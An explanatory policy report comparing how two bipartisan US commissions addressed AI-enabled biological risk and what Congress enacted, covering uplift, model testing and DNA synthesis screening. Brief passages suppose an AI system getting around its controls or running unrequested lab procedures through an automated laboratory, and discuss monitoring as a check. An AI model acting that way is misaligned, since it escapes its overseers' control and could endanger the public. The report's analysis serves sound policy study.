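# How two bipartisan US commissions treated AI-enabled biological risk, and what Congress accepted

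## Who the two commissions are and how support for their proposals can be judged

AI-enabled biological risk is the added chance of serious biological harm from AI systems that help people plan, design or make a dangerous agent, such as a virus or toxin. Two bipartisan US commissions have advised on it. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, or the Biotechnology Commission) is a temporary body Congress created to study how biotechnology affects national security. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (the Biodefense Commission) is a private group of former senior officials that has examined US defenses against biological threats since 2014.

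Neither commission can make law or direct an agency, so their proposals take effect only when Congress or the executive branch acts on them. Lawmakers can back a proposal with very little commitment or a good deal of it. Agreement on a proposal should therefore be judged by how far it advanced toward adoption after the commission published it, and by who supported it along the way.

### The two commissions

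Congress set up the Biotechnology Commission through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2022. The NDAA is the annual defense policy law, to which lawmakers attach many unrelated measures. The founding text, available as the U.S. Congress's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), provides for 12 members. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's armed services committee each choose one member of Congress and one person from outside it. The four party leaders of the House and Senate choose one person each. Each party therefore fills six seats, whichever party controls either chamber.

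The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense was not created by statute. It describes itself as a privately funded entity covering natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. It now sits within the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

| | Biotechnology Commission | Biodefense Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | NDAA for fiscal 2022 | 2014 |
| Legal status | Independent commission in the legislative branch | Private body at the Atlantic Council |
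| Funding | Federal; may not accept gifts of money | Private |
| Leaders | Sen. Todd Young (R), chair; Michelle Rozo, vice chair | Tom Ridge (R) and Donna Shalala (D), co-chairs |
| Members by party | Two Republican and two Democratic lawmakers, plus seven experts and former officials | Former officials of both parties, among them Fred Upton (R), Susan Brooks (R) and Anna Eshoo (D) |
| Sitting lawmakers | Four of 11 | None |
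| Main reports | Interim report, December 2023; action plan, April 2025 | Blueprints for biodefense, 2015 and 2024 |
| Status in autumn 2026 | Still publishing; expects to dissolve in December 2026 | Active |

Published counts of the Biotechnology Commission's members differ. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), a briefing from the research arm of Congress, gives 12, the number in the statute. The commission's own roster, *About the Commissioners*, lists 11. The missing member is probably the first chair, Jason Kelly, who runs the synthetic biology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Inside Defense reported that he was selected to lead a 12-member body, but his name no longer appears on the roster. The four lawmakers on the commission are Young of Indiana, Senator Alex Padilla of California, Representative Stephanie Bice of Oklahoma and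 Representative Ro Khanna of California.

December 2026 is the better end date to use for NSCEB, though it rests on the commission's own statement. Under the original statute, the commission would close 18 months after submitting its final report, which came out on April 8, 2025. That puts the limit at October 8, 2026, but NSCEB released a paper on fertilizer on October 15, according to Legal 500's *NSCEB Publishes Paper On How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply* (2026). A bill that Khanna introduced in October 2024, which Bill Sponsor's *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024) reproduces, would have set the end at December 31, 2026, and validated appointments that missed the statutory deadline. The Wikipedia article *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* states that Congress did not enact that proposal. Congress may have put the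 same wording in another law, which would explain both the December date and the October 15 paper. The timing of the final report offers some support for this explanation. The reporting deadline had already grown from two years to three, and Khanna's bill would have added six months. The April 2025 report missed the three-year deadline but fell within the proposed extension.

The two commissions also started with different subjects. The Biodefense Commission has focused on biological danger from the start, while Congress told the Biotechnology Commission to examine biotechnology as it relates to the Defense Department's missions. The 12 topics Congress listed begin with competitiveness and include investment, workforce and data sharing. They also include "digital biosecurity" and the risks of military biotechnology, but AI is not listed by name. The commission took up AI anyway, as the Congressional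 Research Service noted.

Members of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense know how health security laws pass. Eshoo, who joined in September 2025, had worked with Upton on the 21st Century Cures Act and with Brooks on renewing the main pandemic preparedness law in 2019 (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025). The newest member, Raj Panjabi, ran global health security and biodefense in the Biden White House (Atlantic Council, *Dr. Raj Panjabi takes on new role as commissioner with the Bipartisan*, 2026). But none of them can now introduce or vote on bills, so they depend on current members of Congress, including Upton's former colleagues, to act. Upton called for bipartisan legislation on biodefense research after a meeting in Ann Arbor (WEMU, *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense at the Atlantic Council explores biological threats*, 2026).

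### How AI bears on biological risk

Large language models, the systems behind general chatbots, learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language. A person with little training could ask one how to grow a virus or why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as genomes and protein structures, to predict or design proteins, genes or other biological molecules. They generally take more expertise to use, and their output is sequences and structures instead of laboratory advice.

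In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Biodefense Commission wrote that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen. It added that design tools can predict how genetic changes will affect an organism and help create molecules that never existed in nature. The usual worry about chatbots is that more people could attempt an attack, while the concern about design tools is more often that a skilled team could make a more dangerous biological agent.

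General-purpose AI models and biological AI tools need different policies, because a few large companies run the leading chatbots and can refuse requests, while academic groups release many biological design tools for anyone to download. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological security, therefore makes separate recommendations for each.

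Uplift is the measurable increase in what a person can do with an AI system compared with what they could do without it. Someone who has already tried a task is no longer new to it, so researchers usually estimate uplift by comparing similar groups, one with the AI system and one with ordinary resources such as a search engine. In a hypothetical study where 10 of 100 novices completed a laboratory procedure without AI and 15 of 100 completed it with AI, the uplift would be five percentage points. A chatbot may give alarming answers but provide very little uplift if the same information is in any textbook.

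Model evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities (in this report, biological ones) before or after its release. Some evaluations use written questions, while others have people do real laboratory work with the model's help. High scores on written questions show that a model has relevant knowledge, but they don't show whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models.

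A design on a computer does no biological harm until somebody makes the molecule, and many laboratories order custom DNA or RNA from commercial suppliers. Synthesis screening means checking those orders, and the customers who place them, before the supplier makes or ships the material. Typically the supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous agents and asks whether the buyer has a legitimate use for it. This check applies whether a person copied the sequence from a database or an AI model designed it. AI design tools complicate the comparison because they may propose a sequence that resembles no listed agent but functions like one. The Biodefense Commission includes "adaptive" screening in its list of AI priorities.

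Most proposals in this field concern misuse, in which a person uses AI to help cause harm deliberately. An AI system might also act against its developers' wishes, by pursuing a biological task that nobody asked for or getting around controls on what it may do. Refusing requests from suspicious users would not stop it, so the developer would need to limit and monitor the system itself. Synthesis screening could still help, because the system would need physical material from somewhere. A third risk is accidental release. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) says accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability, at a time when AI is expanding what biological researchers can do. The remedies for these are mostly laboratory safety measures.

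### How a commission proposal travels through the NDAA

A commission proposal usually becomes law as a provision, or section, of a larger bill, most often the NDAA. The commission drafts language and offers it to the armed services committees, whose chairs can include it in the committee's first draft. Members can also add it by amendment, and committees often adopt amendments "en bloc", in groups with a single vote. NSCEB's *biotech further cemented as top tech priority for defense* lists several biotechnology items that entered the House bill this way. After each chamber has its version, senior members negotiate a common text. They may do this without a formal conference, as they did for the act that created NSCEB, according to NGAUS's *FY22 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a summary by the National Guard Association. An explanatory statement in the Congressional Record (2021)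 then sets out, section by section, which chamber proposed a provision and whether the final agreement includes it. Leaders of other committees can block provisions that affect their jurisdiction. Both chambers vote on the whole package, and the president signs it. The package can be very broad. The fiscal 2025 act, as shown in the U.S. Congress's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), has seven divisions, including one for the State Department and one for the intelligence agencies with its own sections on biotechnology. The act also contained provisions that NSCEB had proposed in May 2024, according to its *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024).

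### What each grade of support costs

Support for a proposal comes in six grades: a commissioner's signature, introduction as a bill, passage by a committee, enactment, funding and execution.

Signing a commission report carries little political risk for a sitting lawmaker. The report bundles dozens of proposals, so a member who dislikes one can accept it for the sake of the rest, and there is no roll-call vote for an opponent to cite at election time. Former officials risk even less because they no longer face voters. Signatures from both parties show that the signers found the package acceptable.

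Introducing a bill is also little evidence of support, because any one member can do it and most bills go no further. Even sponsors from both parties may not be new supporters, since they may have helped write the proposal. In September 2026 the Biotechnology Commission announced two bills to protect biological data and biotechnology facilities. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* lists five sponsors, and three of them, Young, Bice and Khanna, are commissioners. Their sponsorship mostly repeats a position they had already taken. The other two, Senator Maggie Hassan and Representative Scott Peters, do add evidence of support, but both are Democrats, so the bills' only Republican sponsors at introduction sat on the commission.

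Matching a bill to a recommendation also takes judgment. The Congressional Research Service noted that H.R. 1326, on joint research by the Energy and Agriculture Departments, could address part of the commission's first recommendation. The House passed that bill on March 24, 2025, two weeks before the commission published its report, so the overlap is not evidence that the report persuaded anyone.

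Passage by a committee is stronger evidence of support, because the chair has to give the measure time and members have a chance to object. In a recorded vote, each member also takes a public position. An en bloc vote, which covers several measures at once, is weaker evidence because it shows only that no member cared enough to have the measure considered separately.

A proposal's enactment is much better evidence of support than an individual lawmaker's vote for the bill that contains it. The House passed the NDAA for fiscal 2022 by 363 to 70, according to The Lobby News' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*, but the law authorized $768.2 billion, a figure from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*. Few members can have based their vote on a section about a biotechnology commission. The negotiation before the final vote is a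 better guide to support for a single provision, because a provision survives only if nobody with the power to remove it does so.

The NDAA authorizes appropriations but provides no budget authority, according to LegiList's summary of the fiscal 2025 act, *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*. The money comes through separate appropriations laws, where a biotechnology program competes with other uses of federal money. Lawmakers who fund the program give up something else, so an appropriation is good evidence that they consider it a priority.

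Agencies and their contractors are mainly responsible for execution, which can lag years behind funding. Congress appropriated funds for plants under BioMADE, a program for making products with biological processes, but IANS's *China outpacing US in biotech race* reports that none of the three announced facilities was operating by June 2026. In the same article, Young says policymakers have "moved forward on more than half" of the commission's recommendations. That phrase could cover anything from a newly introduced bill to a working program, so the recommendations need to be sorted by grade before the figure can be used to measure success.

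### Why party and ideology are different tests

A bill with one sponsor from each party is bipartisan even if the two usually vote alike. Cross-ideological support, which comes from lawmakers with very different voting records, is stronger evidence of broad backing because these lawmakers rarely agree out of habit.

A common measure of that distance is the DW-NOMINATE score, which the academic project Voteview publishes for every member of Congress. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the underlying method. It gives each lawmaker a position on a map and gives each roll call two positions, one for the outcome if the measure passes and one for the outcome if it fails. Lawmakers tend to vote for the outcome nearer to them, with some random error. In the model, the value that a lawmaker places on an outcome is

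U = β · exp(−½ Σ wₖ²dₖ²) + ε

where dₖ is the distance between lawmaker and outcome on dimension k, wₖ is the weight of that dimension, β sets how much distance matters relative to chance, and ε is the random error. A computer searches for the positions that make the actual votes most probable. The first dimension corresponds roughly to the familiar division between liberals and conservatives and runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). A Democrat at −0.1 and a Republican at +0.1 make a bipartisan pair, and so do a Democrat at −0.6 and a Republican at +0.6, but agreement between the latter two is far more surprising.

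The score summarizes votes on all subjects, and Congress has held few roll calls on AI or DNA synthesis, so it cannot show what a member thinks about either. It can also make members look too moderate if they vote against their own party because a bill does not go far enough.

Opposition can cross ideological lines too. In December 2024 negotiators left the Biosecure Act, which restricts federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, out of the NDAA. Two of the four lawmakers with power over the matter had refused to accept it, according to BioCentury's *Biosecure setback amid lawmakers' push to reduce reliance on China* (2024). They were Senator Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican from Kentucky, and Representative Jamie Raskin, a progressive Democrat from Maryland. A later NDAA included a version of the act, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in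 the National Defense Authorization Act*.

Competition with China is the most widely shared concern in biotechnology policy, and it can make agreement on biological risk look broader than it is. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*, a 2026 legal survey, describes Washington's "biosecurity" concern largely as fear that China will obtain Americans' genetic and health data, along with alarm at an illegal laboratory that Chinese nationals ran in California. A lawmaker can feel strongly about these issues without having a view on whether a chatbot helps a novice make a virus.

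Lawmakers also differ in how much they distrust risky virus research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, which in a virus may include spreading more easily. The House committee's version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA banned funding for it, according to the section list at Congress.wiki. Members who want such a ban may welcome tighter controls on laboratories and dangerous DNA but have little trust in the health agencies and scientists who would run them.

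Dislike of regulation is a reason to oppose mandatory screening and testing, and the Biotechnology Commission has itself argued for lighter rules on biotechnology products. In a January 2026 paper, summarized in Mondaq's *NSCEB Paper Outlines Policy Options To Modernize Oversight Of Biotechnology Products*, it asked Congress to "reduce unnecessary regulatory burden". A member can support both that and a duty to screen DNA orders, but the duty is harder to support for someone who objects to federal mandates in general.

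Concerns about AI do not follow party lines closely. Both parties have members of Congress who fear that AI could be misused and others who mainly fear that safety rules would slow American companies and help Chinese ones. A proposal to use AI in disease surveillance can win over both groups, but requiring companies to test their models for biological dangers means siding with one group over the other.

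## What the Biotechnology Commission wrote about AI and biological risk

The Biotechnology Commission wrote about AI and biology in an interim report in December 2023, four white papers in January 2024 and its action plan of April 2025. It treated AI mainly as a way to speed up American biotechnology, while warning that people could misuse it. The most specific ideas for overseeing AI models appeared in the white papers, which staff wrote and which did not necessarily reflect the commission's official positions. None of the 18 top-priority recommendations in the action plan, NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), mentions AI by name.

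### The interim report of December 2023

NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023) mostly described what the commissioners planned to study before making their main recommendations. They had held their first official meeting in April of that year.

The commission discussed AI chiefly as a research tool. It wrote that models that predict a protein's structure from its genetic sequence were already helping drug developers design molecules with less wasted effort, and that better biological data would make such models more useful. It planned to study how to help researchers adopt these tools, how to improve the data and what safeguards might be necessary. In the one-sentence item on safeguards, the commission wrote that people could misuse advanced computing systems and that it needed to understand which protections would make sense.

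The commissioners explained this brevity by saying that other government bodies had already examined the promise and risks of AI in depth, so the commission would concentrate on helping experts use it responsibly. Because other advisory groups had studied defense against biological weapons, the commission also limited its biodefense work to how new technology raises or lowers the barriers to making them. The commissioners complained that talk of biotechnology in much of the Defense Department "focuses overwhelmingly on bioweapons". They wanted the department to pay more attention to products such as explosives and new materials.

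Three of the 19 pages on the commission's future work deal with misuse. They cover threats from foreign governments, non-state groups and accidents. The commissioners observed that smaller and cheaper equipment could make central oversight harder, and that no codified best practices existed for DNA synthesis screening or for safeguards built into synthesizers, the machines that write DNA. They planned to assess how to codify such practices and who should carry them out. They noted that some companies were already checking orders for "sequences of concern" as well as for known pathogens, without any federal incentive.

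At the end of 2023, the commission had barely connected AI with misuse. The interim report's chapter on misuse refers to emerging technologies in general and doesn't single out AI, and its passage on AI has only one line about misuse.

The commission's early contacts and requests leaned toward industry. By November 2023 it had engaged with about 340 organizations, just over half of which (174) were companies or industry associations. It had drafted three bills, all on agriculture or the regulation of biotechnology products, and had endorsed four more for the farm bill. Its letters to officials asked for investment in biotechnology and biomanufacturing. None of these requests concerned DNA screening or testing AI models.

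### What staff wrote about risk in January 2024

A month later the commission released four short papers on what it calls AIxBio, the combination of AI and biotechnology. Staff wrote them with input from the "expert Commissioners", a phrase that seems to exclude the four members of Congress on the commission.

NSCEB's *White Paper 1* (2024) lists three risks. The first is that Americans will use AI too little and fall behind competitors, the second is that inaccurate models will waste researchers' time, and the third is that someone will use AI to create and spread a harmful biological agent. NSCEB's *White Paper 2* (2024) covers only benefits. Its examples include a tool from Harvard and Oxford researchers that predicts virus variants, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory program for developing antibodies quickly, and robots that make and test proteins and DNA on their own.

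NSCEB staff discussed biological risk in detail in *White Paper 3* (2024). They advised policymakers to consider the type of AI tool, the user's skill in biology, and the user's intent. Their ratings for chatbots and biological design tools as of January 2024 were as follows:

| | Amateur | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | May wrongly believe that he or she knows enough to make a weapon | No current concern |
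| Biological design tool | No current concern, because an amateur probably could not use it | Could design more harmful pathogens, or ones that evade screening or detection; small chance of a harmful design by accident |

The rating for an expert with a chatbot is hard to reconcile with the rest of the staff's table. Staff listed help with troubleshooting experiments and ideas for developing or dispersing new pathogens among the chatbot's advantages to such a user. Both would increase the risk if the expert were an attacker.

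The paper's main conclusion was that chatbots did not then significantly increase the risk of somebody creating a biological weapon. Staff reasoned that chatbots offered no information beyond what was already on the internet and could not supply the hands-on training that laboratory work requires. For example, an attacker might use a chatbot to find a mutation that makes a virus spread faster, but published papers already describe the mutation, and putting it into a virus takes long practice.

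The first reason does not settle the question of uplift, because a chatbot that repeats only published facts could still help someone who would not otherwise have found, understood or combined them. The second reason is stronger, but it was a claim about what novices can do in a laboratory. It needed experiments to support it, and staff acknowledged that few existed. They wrote that most of what was known came from demonstrations by researchers, and that nobody had yet shown whether the risky genetic sequences that design tools had produced on a computer would work as harmful agents. They called for safe, systematic ways to find out.

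The staff's conclusion also applied only to the models of the time. They urged developers to think about guardrails before chatbots became more sophisticated. They also foresaw a problem with systems that join a chatbot to biological design tools. These systems would let people give plain-language instructions to software that had previously required computing expertise. One company had already announced such a product, although only its employees could use it. If similar products became widely available, amateurs could use tools that the staff had assumed amateurs could not use.

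### The 2024 proposals for overseeing AI models

NSCEB's *White Paper 4* (2024) contains 11 policy options, only three of which are mainly about biological danger. Seven would promote innovation, for instance by giving biologists more computing power. Two concern oversight of AI models. The other two appear under the heading of future risk, but one of those is an analysis of how the United States compares with its rivals.

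The most developed of these is an independent group to assess the risks of AI models. Congress would authorize the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set up and oversee the group in consultation with the intelligence agencies. Its members would be experts from universities and companies. They would adjust their assessments to the type of model and biological risk, and would have to work fast enough not to stifle innovation. Staff did not propose requiring developers to submit their models or giving the group power to stop a release.

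The other oversight option was guidance on publishing computer code from models that could cause harm. Research agencies would convene AI developers and scientific journals to write the guidance, and the same group could agree on guardrails for publicly available models. The guidance would matter most for biological design tools that anyone can download. The third option was a yearly intelligence assessment of AI-enabled biological risk and possible countermeasures. It would be unclassified, perhaps with a classified annex, so that Congress and the public could see the case for any new oversight.

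Four organizations that work on biosecurity responded to the commission in April 2024: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biological program and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), they welcomed much of the white paper but asked for legal requirements where staff had suggested guidance. They wanted developers of highly capable models to test them for pandemic-level risks before release and fix any they found. They also wanted every DNA supplier to screen orders and customers, and every buyer to use only suppliers that do.

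Hopkins and colleagues argued that screening DNA orders was essential but came late, after a dangerous design already existed, and that testing the AI model could catch the problem earlier. They proposed starting with models that make it easier to bring back extinct or laboratory-only viruses with pandemic potential, or to create new biological constructs that could start a pandemic. They thought rules confined to these dangers would not affect the vast majority of AI work in biology.

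That argument is persuasive about restrictions but less so about testing. Finding the few models that pose a pandemic risk requires testing a larger number that turn out to be harmless, and their developers would bear part of the burden. The white paper's emphasis on speed addresses that burden, but not what happens if a company declines a voluntary assessment.

The two sides also disagreed about competition. NSCEB staff wanted to compare American and foreign capabilities so that the government could calibrate its oversight and avoid giving up an advantage. The four organizations agreed that the comparison would be useful, but they thought oversight should be based mainly on the danger to the public. The disagreement matters most when a safety test would slow American developers and a foreign rival skips it. Under the staff's approach, the rival's progress is a reason to relax the test, while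 the four organizations see the potential harm from a model as the same whichever country is ahead.

### AI in the 2025 action plan

By April 2025 the commission had become more alarmed about China. Its interim report had described the United States as the global leader in biotechnology, but Young and Rozo wrote in their introduction to the action plan that the country was now falling behind in key areas. The commission based the plan on more than 1,800 consultations, site visits and a review of classified and unclassified material. Outside readers can't check the classified material, so they can't fully judge the commission's assessment of foreign threats.

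The plan's opening chapters present AI as the main reason for urgency. NSCEB described biology as changing from a field of discovery into a field of design. Its main example is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, which determines much of what they do. A single protein has about 10^300 possible shapes, and working through them all would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold predicts most structures to within the width of an atom. In a diagram of future research, the commission combined such models with powerful computers, biological data and automated experiments. It suggested that work that now takes years or decades and costs billions of dollars could take days to months and cost thousands.

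The commission also expected these abilities to spread. It predicted in its action plan that people will soon engineer biology as easily as they now use computers, and it welcomed machines for writing DNA that cost only tens of thousands of dollars. In 2023 it had listed wider access and cheaper DNA synthesis among the sources of risk. The two statements are compatible, since cheap tools help both honest researchers and attackers. But in 2024 the commission's staff had seen no concern about amateurs and design tools because amateurs could not use them, and that reason will stop holding if the action plan's forecast is right.

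In the plan's opening chapters, the attacker is nearly always a foreign power. Four scenarios show what might happen if the United States fails to act: enemies field genetically enhanced soldiers, release microbes that eat away at bridges and roads, spread diseases designed for American crops, or cut off medicine supplies. AI comes up in the second, where biotechnology "supercharged by AI" could help adversaries cause damage that nobody can see or stop. The chapters also raise the question of what would follow if an adversary engineered pathogens and used them against Americans. They contain no scenario in which a lone person or small group makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, the case that staff had considered in 2024.

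This focus affects the remedy, because leading the field looks like protection if the danger comes from a rival state. The commission wrote that mastering biotechnology is the best deterrent against biological weapons. Better vaccines and faster detection would help against any attacker, but technological leadership does less to stop a person inside the United States from misusing an American model or ordering DNA from an American supplier.

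### Section 4.4 and the proposed Commerce Department entity

The action plan deals with prevention in section 4.4, "Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology". The section centers on laboratories, DNA synthesis and the institutions that oversee them, and much of it criticizes how the federal government has handled biological risk.

NSCEB called moratoria a blunt tool. A moratorium stops a whole category of research, so it can halt useful work, such as studying how a virus might change, along with the experiments that prompted the concern. The commission instead favored closer oversight that lets research continue, which requires agencies that know enough to tell dangerous projects from safe ones. This position is notable because two of the commission's members were Republican lawmakers, and the House committee's version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA later included a ban on funding gain-of-function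 research.

The commission also criticized the government for reacting to technology after the fact, citing the slow creation of the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, now called CAISI. If the commissioners objected to the delay, they presumably thought the office was necessary, so the passage is some evidence that they still supported model evaluation in 2025.

In a section mainly about laboratories and DNA synthesis, the Commission also criticized the lists of dangerous organisms on which many biosecurity rules depend. A list gives laboratories and DNA suppliers a clear rule, but it covers only agents that are already known. Staff had warned in 2024 that an expert could use a biological design tool to create DNA that gets past screening, so AI makes this weakness more serious. The alternative is to judge a sequence by what it is likely to do, but that is harder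 to define in a regulation and harder for suppliers to apply.

Responsibility for these rules is split among several agencies, and the rules can go a long time without revision. The commission cited guidance that took 13 years to update, the same interval as between the health department's first guidance on screening synthetic DNA, in 2010, and its 2023 revision. DeepMind released AlphaFold during those years, in 2021 by the commission's account. An agency that wanted to keep its guidance current would have needed specialists in both AI and biology, and the commission's interim report had said that the government had too few people with biological training.

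The commission responded with Recommendation 4.4a, which would have Congress direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible biotechnology research and innovation". Axios' *Sen. Todd Young readies AI biotech bill package* (2025) said a new entity at the Commerce Department would do this by carrying out safety evaluations, funding projects in "biosafety-by-design" and standardizing best practices. Biosafety by design generally means building protection into an organism or tool from the start, for example by engineering a microbe that cannot survive outside the laboratory.

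Giving this work to one entity would address the problems of scattered responsibility and slow updates if the entity had enough staff and other agencies followed its standards. One advantage of choosing the Commerce Department is that it already houses NIST and CAISI, so it has experience with technical standards and AI testing. The department also promotes American industry, which could make companies more willing to cooperate but could make the entity reluctant to delay a profitable product. According to Axios, Young was preparing a bill on the subject in August 2025 as part of a larger package on AI and biotechnology.

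### Whether the 2024 ideas about AI models reached the plan

Several of the 2024 options clearly correspond to section titles and top-priority recommendations in the 2025 plan, but the options for overseeing AI models are harder to find there.

| White paper option, January 2024 | Closest match in the plan's section titles and top priorities, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Central office to collect and standardize biological data | Web of Biological Data, under the Energy Department (4.1a) |
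| Comparison of US and foreign capabilities | Office of Global Competition Analysis (1.3) |
| International working group on AI and biology | Money for international biotechnology policy and research (6.1a) |
| Yearly intelligence assessment of AI-enabled biological risk | Possibly the "foresight capabilities" of the same competition office (1.3) |
| Independent group to assess AI models | Possibly the safety evaluations of the Commerce entity (4.4a) |
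| Guidance on publishing potentially harmful code | None |

The idea of cloud labs, automated laboratories that researchers operate remotely, also carried over into a bill for a national network of them, which Young and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, introduced in the summer of 2025.

The independent testing group matters most. Both the 2024 option and recommendation 4.4a would place risk assessment in the Commerce Department, because NIST is part of that department. The "safety evaluations" Axios mentioned could include tests of AI models, but could also mean reviews of organisms, laboratories or research projects. The plan's executive summary does not mention tests of AI models, so it does not explain why they are absent from the top priorities.

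The commission's staff explicitly proposed oversight of AI models in a January 2024 paper, but the commission did not put it among its first goals in the April 2025 report. This is a difference in emphasis between a staff paper and an official report, not a reversal by the commissioners, who had never formally adopted the staff's proposal. By 2025, a plan to outcompete China also had more support in Congress than a new check on American AI companies, although the executive summary contains no evidence that this affected the commissioners' choice.

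### How much of the plan concerns biological risk

The 18 top-priority recommendations are the best guide to what the commissioners wanted Congress to do first. They fall into groups by main purpose, though a few fit more than one.

| Main purpose | Number | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting China's access or reducing dependence on foreign suppliers | 4 | 2.5a, 2.5b, 3.3a, 4.2a |
| Helping or protecting US industry | 4 | 2.1a, 2.2a, 2.3a, 2.4a |
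| Workforce and government expertise | 3 | 5.1a, 5.1b, 5.2a |
| Military use of biotechnology | 2 | 3.1a, 3.2a |
| Research and data | 2 | 4.1a, 4.3a |
| Federal coordination and work with allies | 2 | 1.1a, 6.1a |
| Safe and secure biotechnology | 1 | 4.4a |

A broader count might raise the total from one recommendation in 18 to three. It would add 2.4a, which would treat biotechnology facilities and data as critical infrastructure, and 3.1a, on ethical principles for military use. Neither addition is about preventing someone from making a dangerous agent.

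Page counts give a similar result. Section 4.4 takes up six of the 105 pages in the plan's six chapters of recommendations, again just under 6 percent. The section on simplifying regulation for biotechnology companies has nine pages, and the one on biological data has 11. Page counts are a useful check because they cover the whole body of the plan, while the count of top priorities leaves out 31 of the 49 recommendations.

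Biological risk is more prominent in the plan's statement of principles. One of its four "principles for action" calls for international work on biosafety and biosecurity standards, "including China where prudent", to prevent both deliberate and accidental harm. This is a notable concession, since the plan's stated strategy is to make America innovate faster and slow China down. Pathogens can cross borders, so the United States benefits if Chinese laboratories are safe. But the only top priority on international work, 6.1a, would add biotechnology to a State Department fund for policy, research and secure supply chains, and the plan's summary of it does not mention biosafety.

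The glossary in NSCEB's *Appendices* (2026) defines biodefense broadly, as action against natural, accidental and deliberate threats to people, animals, plants and the environment. Many of the plan's industrial measures could contribute to biodefense under that definition, since more domestic manufacturing capacity would help the country produce vaccines and drugs in an outbreak. This benefit would be a side effect, however, and would come mostly after the outbreak had started.

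The commissioners may have written little about the risk for reasons other than thinking it was small. Congress had asked them about defense and competitiveness, and they had announced in 2023 that they would leave most of biodefense to others. One broad recommendation can also give an agency more to do than several narrow ones. Still, the figures show that a lawmaker could carry out nearly all of the plan's top priorities without taking any position on AI-enabled biological risk.

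### AI systems that act without a human attacker

The interim report and the white papers do not consider an AI system that causes biological harm on its own. All the risks in the staff's 2024 analysis involve a human user, since two of its three questions were about the user's skills and intentions. The staff also considered accidental harm, but this would still depend on a person deciding to do an experiment. A model trained on incomplete or biased data might mislead a well-meaning researcher, who could then create something more dangerous than intended.

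The same documents describe equipment that would make possible a different kind of accident, in which an AI system connected to an automated laboratory orders materials and carries out a procedure nobody asked for. Staff praised robots that design and run experiments without supervision, and recommended a national network of cloud labs to speed up autonomous experimentation. The action plan's diagram of future research also relies on automated experiments.

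Hopkins and colleagues came closer to a safeguard for this problem, although they were thinking of human misuse. They wanted cloud labs to verify samples, check customers' identities, and record who had access and which experiments were complete. Identity checks would not help if the AI system was working through an approved user's account, but the experiment records might if someone reviewed them quickly enough to intervene.

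In the scenarios in the action plan's executive summary, the threat also comes from human enemies. The plan recommends staying ahead of them, which would not help with an AI system that American researchers had built and connected to a laboratory.

### What both parties' signatures can show

The three sets of documents differ in how strongly they show agreement. The white papers show what staff and some commissioners were willing to discuss. The action plan carries the names of two Republican and two Democratic lawmakers, so its language on risk was acceptable to all four.

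Recommendation 4.4a is worded broadly. It would direct the executive branch to advance safe and responsible research, whereas 2.5b would prohibit certain companies from using particular Chinese suppliers and 2.2a would establish and fund an investment fund. Members of Congress who want mandatory DNA screening can support 4.4a, and so can those who prefer voluntary standards, because it doesn't specify how strict the rules should be. The parties and their members are most likely to divide over that question.

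The commission also changed how it described its concern. In 2023 it wrote of technology that might harm or marginalize vulnerable people, and it planned to study groups that had suffered disproportionately. The 2025 executive summary ties responsible innovation to American values and interests. Republicans probably find the newer wording easier to support, though Bice, one of the Republican commissioners, had already devoted her statement in the interim report to ethical standards. In their statements, the other three lawmakers wrote about the opportunities in biotechnology and what it could do for the country.

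Because the commissioners endorsed the plan as a whole, their signatures show much less about which parts they considered most important. Young's signature doesn't show whether he cares a great deal about section 4.4 or accepted it as a reasonable part of a plan about China.

The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to draw private capital into biotechnology, and included a table of costs for its recommendations. Signing the request did not commit anyone to provide the money, so the signatures are weak evidence of willingness to pay. In October 2023 the commissioners urged the House and Senate appropriations committees to give as much as possible to the Defense Production Act account, which the Defense Department uses to invest in biomanufacturing, but both committees proposed cutting the account.

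## What the Biodefense Commission wrote about AI

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI one of its priority technologies for the first time in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The commission had presented AI as a defensive tool in 2021 and as a danger for the government to study in 2024. The July 2026 update combines the two views, and nearly all of its recommendations are for investment. The commissioners noted that no federal rule requires AI developers to test their models for biological risk before release, but they did not ask Congress for one.

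### The reports of 2015 and 2021

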